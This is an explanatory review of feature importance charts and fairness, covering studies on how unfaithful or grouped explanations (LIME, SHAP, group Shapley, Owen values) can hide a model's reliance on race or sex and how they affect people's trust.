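An explanation is faithful if the features it marks as important are the ones the model depends on. Overlap between features can make a chart unfaithful by accident, but a model's owner can also make it unfaithful on purpose. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), which covers 175 articles, describes attacks on methods such as LIME and SHAP. Some of these attacks exploit the altered cases that the methods feed to a model. A dishonest owner can build a model that recognises these cases and makes fair predictions on them, so the explanation describes behaviour that real applicants never encounter.

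A false chart looks just like a true one, so readers have to judge it by something other than its appearance. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested what readers rely on. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers. One task was to tell pneumonia from a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) in chest X-rays. The others involved telling butterflies apart, which the researchers taught some participants to do.

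Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a faithfulness score, the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation's result matched or was close to the model's. The researchers invented the models and the explanations so that they could separately vary whether the score was very high or very low and whether the highlighted area was where an expert would look. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

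When doctors judged the X-rays, a medically sensible highlight raised their ratings by 1.81 points if the explanation was faithful and by 1.11 points if the on-screen score showed that it was unfaithful. Faithfulness made a difference of 0.82 points for sensible highlights and 0.11 for odd ones, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The doctors mostly trusted a model whose explanation matched what they already knew, even when they could see from the score that the explanation did not describe the model.

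Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, rely on faithfulness. The evidence for this is thin, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and students looking at X-rays hardly responded to either property. The result for experts is more worrying for importance charts. A loan officer who sees "missed payments" at the top will probably find the ranking convincing whether or not it is right, and an ordinary chart has no faithfulness score.

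### Leaving out a prohibited feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, study how an explanation can match a model's predictions almost perfectly and still hide which features the model uses. They sort features into three groups: desired features, which users think the model should use; prohibited features, which users think it should not use; and ambivalent features, which users do not mind either way. An acceptable explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones.

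The explanations are small models, written as if-then rules, that imitate the original model across the whole population. The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree. But an explanation can have high fidelity and still use different features from the original model. In the simplest proof, a table has two columns, one desired and one prohibited, that always hold the same number. The model answers yes whenever the prohibited number is zero or more, and the explanation applies the same rule to the desired number. They agree on every case, so fidelity is 100%, even though the explanation never uses the prohibited feature.

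Real features overlap less neatly, so a second theorem gives a condition for the general case:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here B is the model, E is the best explanation of any kind, and L(E, B) is the share of cases on which they disagree. The restriction error ε_R is how often B disagrees with the best substitute model that meets users' expectations about features. It is close to zero when the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited one. ε_A is the fidelity lost by explaining that substitute with an acceptable explanation rather than the best available one, and ε₊ is the most disagreement that users will tolerate. With invented values of 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%. Users who tolerate 5% disagreement would then accept an explanation that leaves out race, even though the model uses it.

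Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this on 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students reviewed 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. They identified race and gender most clearly as prohibited features, and previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court as the most desired. The researchers then deliberately built a bad model, which used race and gender but neither of the desired features, and wrote three explanations of it.

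In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown | Desired features shown | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
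| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The 70% figure is the clearest evidence about omission, because the explanation behind the 88% figure was partly false: it also listed two features that the model did not use. The other six students could explore the model through several explanations, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted it.

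This trick is harder to carry out with a bar chart. Permutation importance and SHAP measure the original model rather than an imitation, so a column the model relies on heavily should normally get a bar. A lender can still cut the chart off after ten bars. It can also delete the race column and refit the model, and then even a completely faithful chart will have no bar for race.

### Proxies for protected characteristics

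Deleting a column such as race may change very little, because other features can act as proxies that carry much of the same information. Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points of risk for minority applicants. The lender removes the race column, and the refitted score instead adds 2 points for living in certain neighbourhoods, where 90% of minority applicants and 5% of other applicants live. Minority applicants now receive 1.8 extra points on average and others receive 0.1, so the gap has shrunk only from 2 points to 1.7.

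Assuming a linear score and independent features, a neighbourhood bar of 0.69 replaces the race bar of 0.64 on the SHAP chart. Both charts are accurate, but the one without the race bar would reassure many people even though 85% of the gap remains.

Deck and colleagues found articles that treat low importance for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of demographic parity, which means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. They argue that low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness between groups. It is not sufficient because a model can rely on proxies for the sensitive feature. A model can also be fairer when it uses the feature directly. For example, richer students may be able to afford to retake an admissions test until they do well, and a college that knows applicants' backgrounds can allow for this. Its model's chart would show a long bar for background,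 but the model might treat people more fairly than one that ignores background. Whether using a sensitive feature is wrong depends on what the model does with it and on the definition of fairness.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023) tested whether people notice a proxy for gender. The 350 US participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased against women. In one version the profiles listed gender, and in the other they listed the applicant's university, which for some women was a women's college. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women. The women's rate is about two-thirds of the men's, and US anti-discrimination law treats anything below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

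Some participants also saw a local bar chart of how each feature had influenced the prediction. People with the chart were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when gender was one of the bars, but the chart did not significantly change how fair they thought the model was when the bias came through the applicant's university. Some participants accepted how the model weighted the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college."

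In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who saw only the prediction. So even those who noticed the bias made less equal decisions, perhaps because the chart gave them reasons to accept the model's predictions. Their accuracy rose, but the researchers had also built the bias into the outcomes, so following the biased model could improve accuracy.

Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at a much lower rate. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were associated with women. This made people in that version more likely to see the model as unfair, and those with charts went on to approve more women. However, their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither a chart nor a warning. The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm the chart had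 caused. Because every participant received some warning, part of the change could have come just from hearing that fairness mattered.

### Accurate detail that persuades

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) examines what happens when people receive increasing amounts of accurate information that does not help them judge a model. The model in the study used records of 20,000 people who took the US bar exam between 1991 and 1997. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% if it had predicted that everyone would pass.

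Each participant reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass. There were three groups:

- a baseline group of 28, who saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on the model, including the prestigious university it came from
- a group of 27, who also saw statistics on the model's accuracy
- a group of 28, who saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and profiles of three similar candidates.

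The table compares the group that saw everything with the other groups. The last column shows the share of the variation between participants that their group accounts for, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Group that saw everything | Comparison | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two groups) | 14% |
| Errors that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two groups) | 11% |
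| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 (baseline) | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two groups) | 15% |
| Fairness across races, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.9 (baseline) | 8% |

These effects are moderate, and the experiment was small. The accuracy statistics alone raised the rating of racial fairness just as much, to 4.8. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

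The experiment mixes persuasion with omission. Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model. They also showed the real exam results of similar candidates rather than the model's predictions for them, which hid that it failed every Black man. An honest importance chart would have helped a great deal, since only race and gender would have had bars. It would not have shown that the model failed only Black men, but most people would have become suspicious without knowing that.

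Other evidence suggests that the mere presence of an explanation can build trust. Eiband and colleagues found that people sometimes trusted a system about as much with a "placebic" explanation, which contains no information about the model, as with a real one (cited in Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*).

### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

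Explanations can also have the opposite effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, about three-quarters of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The study's model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

In the first part of the research, 438 participants saw seven decisions, each explained with one of six kinds of local display. In the final scenario, a man and a woman were identical in every other feature, but only one of them received a loan. Participants answered factual questions about each decision and rated how biased the model was and how much they trusted it. The table shows the average scores. The ELI5 display is a coloured table of feature contributions, and ceteris-paribus profiles are individual conditional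 expectation curves drawn for one applicant.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchor rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), and the researchers traced this to perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, implying a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Comprehension had no significant effect of its own on trust once the analysis accounted for perceived bias.

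The comprehension test somewhat favoured displays that give each feature's contribution, because participants had to say which feature had mattered most. Correlations also cannot establish causation, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments with altered displays. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

Adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension by 0.68 and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. In the second experiment, people saw a display designed to be easy to understand, for either the biased model or one constrained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Trust was 0.44 higher for the fairer model. The third experiment used only the biased model and varied the design. A more complicated version, with extra curves that appeared under the mouse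 pointer, lowered perceived bias by 0.27 and raised trust by 0.20, but barely changed comprehension. This is a cleaner test of persuasion than the bar exam study, because both versions showed how much sex had influenced each decision.

Personal interest mattered far more than any of these design changes. People trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they thought a refusal would be right. Together, these beliefs made a difference of 1.26 standard deviations in trust.

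All the displays were local, which limits what we can conclude from them about global importance charts. Participants could see that being female had counted against a particular woman, and could compare her with a man who was otherwise the same. A global chart of this model would have a bar for sex, but the bar would look the same if the model had favoured women. Kaufman and colleagues note that seeing sex or age among the features led some people to call even the fairer model discriminatory. A global chart might well arouse the same suspicion, but would give people less information for checking whether it was justified.

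The closest evidence comes from a study by Dodge and colleagues, as summarised by Goyal and colleagues. Explanations based on similar cases helped people notice unequal treatment. A list of every feature and its influence, which is more like an importance chart, made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to call it fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the field, reports the same contrast.

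### When seeing the features is enough

Much of the case for publishing these charts assumes that people who can see what a model uses will notice unfairness. In the experiments above, this held when the display named the protected characteristic and showed its effect on decisions, and no proxy carried the bias. Goyal and colleagues' participants recognised the bias when gender had its own bar, and most of the law students rejected a model whose rules mentioned race.

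A global chart often doesn't meet these conditions. The protected characteristic may be missing from the data or sit inside a broader category. If it has its own bar, the bar doesn't show whether the characteristic raises or lowers the prediction, and averaging can make the bar short if the model harms only a small group. A proxy may have a long bar but a name that doesn't suggest any link to the protected characteristic. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that explanations made without access to a model's internals cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

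When people notice unfairness and trust the model less, the explanation has worked. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) notes that research on visualising AI has traditionally aimed to increase trust, and argues that it now needs to support scepticism as well. By that standard, Kaufman and colleagues' clearest displays succeeded, since they lowered trust in the biased model and raised it for the fairer one. For trust to be calibrated, a chart should increase it only when the model deserves it.

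However, people who are suspicious of a model do not necessarily know which of its predictions are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 laypeople to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone received the same 14 recommendations. Six were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers or male teachers as professors. One group saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty", another saw gender-related words highlighted, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlighting.

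*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Gallaga from the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted thought the system less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. But they were no better at picking out the wrong recommendations to overrule. Their errors fell more evenly on men and women because they reclassified more women as professors, correctly or not. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap between error rates for men and women compared with giving no explanation.

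Counting a lender's decisions can show whether it approves one group less often than another, without any explanation of the model. Deck and colleagues point out more generally that many formal definitions of fairness concern the rates of different outcomes, which an auditor can check directly. An importance chart may then help the auditor look for the cause of a gap. A refused applicant cannot make this check, because it requires the decisions and group membership of many other people, and the lender holds those records.

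## How the importance of a category is computed

To replace many feature bars with a few category bars, a developer has to decide which features belong together and how to combine their contributions into one number per category. Both decisions affect the ranking. With the same model and data, "Payment history" can rank first under one formula and second under another.

### Why developers group features, and who draws the boundaries

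Some models have too many features to chart. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) groups 1,821 features of people's smartphone use into five categories, such as app usage, music and mobility. Grouping also makes exact Shapley calculations feasible. According to *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021), replacing 50 features with five categories reduces the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion.

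Overlap is another reason. When the lender in the earlier example recorded low income in two identical columns, the income bar split in half. A category called "income" would combine the halves into one bar again.

Developers also often split one variable, such as marital status, into a separate column for each possible answer, containing 1 for people who gave that answer and 0 for everyone else. The chart then has separate bars for answers such as "married" and "divorced". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with the columns "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". An explanation can credit a person's low predicted risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

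Experts in the subject often decide which features belong in each category. In *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model*, Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues (2022) used an anatomical atlas to group measurements from the brain scans of 403 people by region. They found that the hippocampus and the putamen helped their model predict Alzheimer's disease but not age or sex. Developers can also group features by source. For example, a hospital might group all the measurements from one device to find out whether the device is worth its cost.

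A clustering algorithm can instead group strongly correlated features. This avoids splitting shared information between categories, but a cluster such as income, postcode and years of education has no obvious name. Au and colleagues think such groups are only meaningful if some underlying factor describes them. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping, and suggest explaining the same predictions with several different groupings.

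Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use an algorithm to group features that interact. In one example, the model is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, and all three features equal 1 for the person in question and 0 on average. Shapley values give each feature 1 point, because X₂ and X₃ share the 2 points they produce together. But changing either of them to 0 would remove both points. Their method puts X₂ and X₃ in one group and gives the group 2 points.

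### Adding bars or adding signed contributions

The quickest way to get a category's bar is to add up the bars of its features:

Summed bars = Σ over features j in the category of Importanceⱼ.

Because the bars ignore sign, this method treats pushes in opposite directions as if they reinforced each other. The alternative is to add the signed contributions for each case first, and only then ignore the sign and average:

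Signed importance = (1/n) × Σ over cases i of | Σ over features j in the category of φⱼ for case i |.

Suppose a category has two features, and for every applicant one adds 2 points to the prediction and the other subtracts 2. Each feature has a bar of 2, so summing the bars gives the category 4. The signed contributions add up to 0 for every applicant, so the signed method gives it 0. Zero is the better answer for someone who wants to know how far the category moves predictions, because it never moves them. But it doesn't mean the model ignores the two features.

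Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, propose the signed method for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. They call the method of summing bars flawed. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on whether feature x was larger than feature z, so the two pushed predictions in opposite directions. When x and z were independent, the bar for the category containing both was slightly longer than either feature's bar but much shorter than the two combined. When they were highly correlated, the category's bar was shorter than either feature's bar. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest that age and medication can behave like this in medical data, because age raises a patient's risk, medication lowers it, and older patients tend to take more medication.

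When bars are summed, a category's importance also depends on how many features it contains. Suppose a model has one feature with a bar of 0.6 and a category of twenty features with bars of 0.05 each. The category's total is 1.0, so it ranks above the single feature even though none of the twenty matters much alone.

Whether this is misleading depends on how the twenty features vary together. If they all record the same fact, they all add 0.05 for some applicants and all subtract 0.05 for the others, so the category moves every prediction by 1.0 and the summed bar is right. If each feature adds or subtracts 0.05 independently, most of the effects cancel, and the category moves a prediction by only about 0.18 on average. The signed method gives 1.0 in the first case and about 0.18 in the second, while summing the bars gives 1.0 in both.

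Bosschieter and colleagues say that the signed method does not artificially inflate the importance of larger categories. This is true when the extra features are useless, because they contribute nothing. But weak contributions still add up. The category's bar of 0.18 is more than three times as long as any one member's bar.

Plagwitz and colleagues warn that adding feature scores can overestimate large categories, while averaging them penalises large categories. Au and colleagues demonstrate the penalty with a simulated outcome that depends equally on three features, two in a category of six and one in a category of two. The larger category is about twice as important, but after averaging the smaller one ranks first, because the larger one also contains four useless features.

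### Shuffling a whole category

To compute the permutation importance of a category, a developer shuffles all its columns together, so that each applicant receives another applicant's complete payment history:

Grouped permutation importance = E[ L(Y, f(X with the category's columns shuffled together)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ].

Shuffling a category's columns together keeps their values consistent with one another. If yesterday's weight and today's weight are in the same category, shuffling cannot create a record of someone losing 50 kilograms overnight. It can still create impossible combinations across categories, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year payment history.

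The sum of the separate permutation bars can be smaller or larger than the category's importance. In the credit example with two identical income columns, each column had a bar of 0.125 under squared error, but shuffling them together gives 0.5, which is twice the sum of their bars. For the two coins whose outcome depends on whether exactly one lands heads, the sum is too large. Shuffling either coin makes half the predictions wrong, and so does shuffling both, so the separate bars of 0.5 add up to 1.0 but the category's importance is 0.5.

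In practice, the separate effects of shuffling groups of features can add up to a very different total from the effect of shuffling them all together. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, wanted to remove unneeded features from a model that ranks images on Pinterest. For predicting whether a user will open a closer view of an image, 189 groups of features seemed dispensable, because shuffling any one of them did not reduce accuracy and usually improved it slightly. The separate improvements added up to 6.554%, but shuffling all 189 groups together improved accuracy by only 3.084%. For predicting whether a user will click through, the separate changes from shuffling the same groups added up to a loss of 10.698%, but shuffling them together produced a gain of 1.996%.

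Developers can also leave out a category and refit the model, which measures something different. Au and colleagues show this with three simulated categories of ten features each. Categories 1 and 2 are near-copies of each other and carry the stronger signal. Category 3 carries a separate, weaker signal.

| Category | Increase in error when shuffled | Increase in error when left out and the model refitted |
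|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 |

The fitted model relies most on categories 1 and 2, but a new model could omit either one because the other supplies the same information. The middle column shows what the current model relies on, while the last column is the relevant one for a lender deciding which data to stop buying.

Even a correct measurement of the model may not reflect how much each category matters in the world. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, three categories had equal influence on the outcome, but the features within some categories were more strongly correlated than in others. A random forest relied more on the categories with stronger correlations. The category with the weakest correlations scored, on average, less than half as high on the permutation-based measures as the one with the strongest.

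Au and colleagues also used the smartphone data to predict how conscientious people were. App usage ranked first on every measure they tried. Shuffling it raised the average squared error by 0.028, from roughly 0.5, compared with a rise of 0.009 for overall phone usage. A separate plot showed that predicted conscientiousness was higher for people who used weather apps more. The bar for app usage could not have shown this, because it doesn't indicate which apps matter or whether using them more raises or lowers the prediction.

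### Treating each category as one player

Shapley values can also be computed for whole categories. Jullum and colleagues treat each category as a single player, so that the method reveals all its features at once. With g categories, the value of category G for one case is

φ_G = Σ over T of [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(T ∪ {G}) − v(T) ],

where T runs over every set of the other categories and v(T) is the expected prediction once all the features in those categories are known. Averaging the absolute values over all cases gives the bars of a global chart.

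The result can differ from the sum of the individual SHAP values. Suppose a lender's model adds 1 point of risk only when an applicant has a missed payment, an overdue balance and a recent job loss. The first two features are in the category "payment history", and job loss stands alone. We compare an applicant who has all three problems with one who has none.

The method gives the whole point to whichever feature it reveals last. Each of the three features comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. Payment history contains two of the features, so its values sum to 2/3, and job loss gets 1/3. If the method treats payment history as a single player, there are only two orders, and each player comes last in one of them, so each gets 1/2.

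Both results are defensible. The sum treats the three features equally, so payment history gets more because it has more of them. The group calculation treats the two categories equally, since neither can produce the point without the other. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it is slower to compute and is not in general a true Shapley value for the category. But the sum has a practical advantage over their method because it always matches the individual SHAP values that software already reports.

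Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each category, and the categories are statistically independent. They add that real applications rarely meet these conditions. Au and colleagues, who divide up a model's performance instead of a single prediction, show that the methods can disagree only if at least three features interact and those features span more than one category, as in the example of the three warning signs.

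Jullum and colleagues' simulations mostly agree with this. For linear models, the gap between the two methods grew as the categories became more correlated, and adding interactions between pairs of features made little difference. In one non-linear model, however, they found a large gap even with independent features and only pairwise interactions. In theory this gap should be zero, so it may be an error from the random sampling they used to estimate the values.

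In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) make a stronger argument for the group calculation: it does not depend on how developers record the information within a category. For example, a lender could record the same information as the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late, or as the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late.

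In their example, an applicant has many payments more than three months late and none less than three months late. A third feature, from another category, is high enough on its own to raise the predicted risk of default from almost 0 to almost 1. In the first version of the table, the long-overdue payments are also enough on their own, so they and the third feature get about 1/2 each. In the second version, both late-payment columns are high, and each of the three features is enough on its own. Each gets about 1/3, so the sum for late payments rises to 2/3. The group calculation gives late payments 1/2 in both versions.

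### Dividing a category's share among its members

People who see a long category bar may want to know which features are responsible. The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, first divides the credit among categories and then divides each category's share among its members. For feature j in category G, it is

Owenⱼ = Σ over T Σ over S of [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] × [ |S|! (|G| − |S| − 1)! / |G|! ] × [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {j}) − v(T ∪ S) ].

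Here T runs over sets of the other categories, as before, and S runs over sets of the other features in G. In effect, the method averages only over feature orders that keep the features of each category next to each other.

The three warning signs have four such orders, because job loss can come before or after payment history, and the two payment features can come in either order. Job loss is last in two of the orders, and each payment feature is last in one.

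| Method | Missed payment | Overdue balance | Payment history in total | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed SHAP values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group Shapley | not given | not given | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) points out that the members' Owen values always add up to the category's group Shapley value. A chart can therefore show the categories first and split them into features later, with the totals unchanged. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses Owen values for a forecasting model with seven inputs for past load, one for each day. It treats the seven days as one player alongside the other variables, then uses the Owen value to divide their share among the days.

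The Owen value can, however, give different values to features with identical roles. The model depends equally on all three warning signs, but job loss gets twice as much credit as a missed payment, only because the developer left it in a category of its own. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) compares several such methods on four classical conditions and finds that the Owen value violates only symmetry, the requirement to treat equivalent features alike.

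Chen and colleagues still recommend the Owen value for credit models. They took an applicant from a public credit dataset and changed one payment from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. This made the applicant's record worse, but the summed Shapley value for late payments fell, while the Owen total did not. However, they compared this applicant with an imaginary person whose features were all zero, including age, and a more realistic comparison might have produced different values.

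A category's total can also be more reliable than its breakdown. Arun and colleagues measured how much each of their 189 groups added in 20 random orders. The total was 3.079%, with a standard error of 0.008 percentage points. But of the 176 groups whose individual shuffling had improved accuracy, only 53 had a positive effect in all 20 orders. A category's breakdown could be unstable in the same way if its members overlap or interact.

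### How the boundaries change the chart

Suppose the feature importance chart for a lender's model has bars of 0.5 for missed payments, 0.4 for sex, 0.3 for overdue balance, 0.3 for income and 0.2 for job type. The table shows four charts that the lender could publish by adding up these bars.

| Categories | Resulting chart |
|---|---|
| None | Missed payments 0.5, sex 0.4, overdue balance 0.3, income 0.3, job type 0.2 |
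| Sex on its own | Payment history 0.8, work and income 0.5, sex 0.4 |
| Sex with income and job type | Applicant profile 0.9, payment history 0.8 |
| Sex with job type only | Financial record 1.1, personal details 0.6 |

The first chart shows that sex is the second most important feature. In the last two, sex is hidden in a category with a harmless label, and the lender can choose whether that category comes first or last. All four charts are built from the same feature bars, added up correctly.

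Signed contributions can hide a sensitive feature even more effectively. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for women, and another feature in the same category subtracts 2 points for most women but hardly any men. The category's bar will be short, but women without the offsetting feature will still score 2 points higher than otherwise identical men.

With the group Shapley method, a category's bar can change even if its own members stay the same. Suppose an outcome requires four features together, and two of them form a category while the other two stand alone. The category and the two single features count as three players and share the credit equally, so the category gets 1/3. If the developer merges the other two features into a second category, there are only two players, and the first category gets 1/2.

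A well-meant grouping can also obscure sensitive features. Jullum and colleagues grouped the features of a car insurance model into personal information, track record and car information. Personal information contained 13 features, including gender, marital status and whether the driver was a single parent, as well as income and distance to work. For a single mother of four, this category increased the predicted chance of a claim the most. They find this unsurprising because she has a long drive to work and two of her children drive. They may be right, but the category's value would look the same if the model had penalised her for being a single mother.

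Letting categories overlap does not solve the problem. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports a simulation in which three heavily overlapping groups all received an importance of 0.0801. The method detected that the groups contained useful information, but not what each contributed.

Merging the values of a single feature can have a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues studied this with US census data and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.99. When the researchers kept the same model but replaced exact ages with twelve age ranges in the data they gave the explanation method, age fell to fifth place, with a value of 0.37.

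In other experiments, the model was refitted each time the age ranges were changed. For some people, age moved by up to 20 places in the importance ranking, and when it had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could bring the importance of race close to zero.

When the researchers refitted the model, some of this change was probably real, since a model that receives only broad age ranges has less information about age. But when the model stays the same, only its description has changed. Hwang and colleagues also show that a dishonest company could choose the ranges to make a protected feature look unimportant. Their results mostly concern explanations of single predictions, but global SHAP bars are averages of the same values.

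### Weak features that matter together

Leaving features ungrouped can mislead people too. If twelve related measurements share one strong signal, each has a short bar, and a chart limited to ten bars might show none of them. Bosschieter and colleagues found examples of this in two medical datasets.

The first dataset contained 1,396 visits by 521 young people aged 12 to 18. A model used 154 features to predict a measure of depressive symptoms that covers feelings such as fear, anxiety and sadness. The researchers sorted the features into nine categories, including sleep, personality and brain networks. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine categories had longer bars. Only one of those five, personality, includes emotional stability.

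The most important category, life events and trauma, included twelve closely related features that counted events by whether they were chronic, whether the person could control them, and whether they turned out well, badly or ambiguously. Only five of the category's features were among the twenty most important, so a reader of the ungrouped chart could have missed how much life events affected the model's predictions.

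The exact ranking is less certain. Bosschieter and colleagues compared their ranking with two others based on permutation. All three put life events and personality in the first two places, but tests of memory and reasoning came third, fifth or seventh depending on the method. Alcohol and drug use came last in two of the rankings and fifth in the other. The researchers favour their own placement of the memory and reasoning tests because it fits the medical literature. This is weak support, since a ranking can match experts' expectations without describing the model correctly.

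A category can also have a long bar even if the model would be almost as accurate without it. A model fitted with only the top three categories was almost as accurate as one with all nine, although the other six had substantial bars. Much of the information in those six was apparently also available from the top three.

The second dataset covered 105,336 patients who had a hip replacement in Pennsylvania, of whom 0.3% died within 90 days. The researchers grouped features of each patient's neighbourhood, including household income, education, internet access and walkability, into a "community" category. This category was about eight times as important as race for predicting death, and more important than age and sex combined. Each community feature had little importance on its own, so an ungrouped chart would not have shown how much the model relied on where patients lived.

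However, this does not show that race matters only an eighth as much as the community, because it compares a single feature with a category of many. The community category also includes the percentages of residents who were born abroad and who do not speak English, which can act as proxies for a patient's race or ethnicity. The community bar may therefore include some of what the model has learned about race. Moving those two features into a category with race would show how much the comparison depends on how the researchers grouped the features.

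## What grouping does for readers

The best-known grouped importance chart is probably the one for the FICO score, a three-digit number that most large US lenders use to judge how likely a person is to repay. FICO's consumer website, myFICO, sorts the data behind the score into five categories. Payment history counts for 35% of the score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, new credit for 10%, and credit mix (the variety of accounts, such as credit cards and a mortgage) for 10%.

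The site warns that these percentages describe the general population. A category can matter more or less for a particular person, and the calculation is different for people who have only recently started using credit. Nobody can measure the exact impact of one factor without the person's whole credit report. For example, FICO (2026) says in an FAQ that new credit makes up only about 10% of the score, but applying for credit can have a greater effect on someone with few accounts or a short history.

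FICO does not always heed this warning itself. In the same list, it reassures newcomers to credit that payment history (about 35%) is more important than length of credit history (about 15%), although it calculates their scores differently. Payment history may well matter more for them too, but the general percentages do not show that.

The case for showing the public five categories rather than a long list of features has four premises:

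1. Fewer bars take less effort to read.
2. Familiar names, such as "payment history", are easier to understand than the names of features.
3. People who spend less effort on the chart understand the model better.
4. The detail that the categories hide does not matter to these readers.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the whole argument by showing lay users either a grouped or an ungrouped global chart of the same model and then asking them factual questions about it. The evidence for all four premises is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from explanations of single predictions, written explanations and models that use fewer features.

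### Fewer bars and less effort

Clinicians who have seen features displayed both individually and in groups say they prefer groups. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) designed a display for a model that predicts whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital. Several of the model's 146 features could describe the same measurement. One feature, for example, recorded whether creatinine, a substance in the blood, had risen by more than a certain amount since its lowest value.

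The researchers drew five prototypes that used SHAP values to explain one patient's predicted risk. Two differed almost only in grouping. One had a bar for each feature, while the other had a bar for each laboratory test or vital sign and listed the individual features when the user hovered over the bar.

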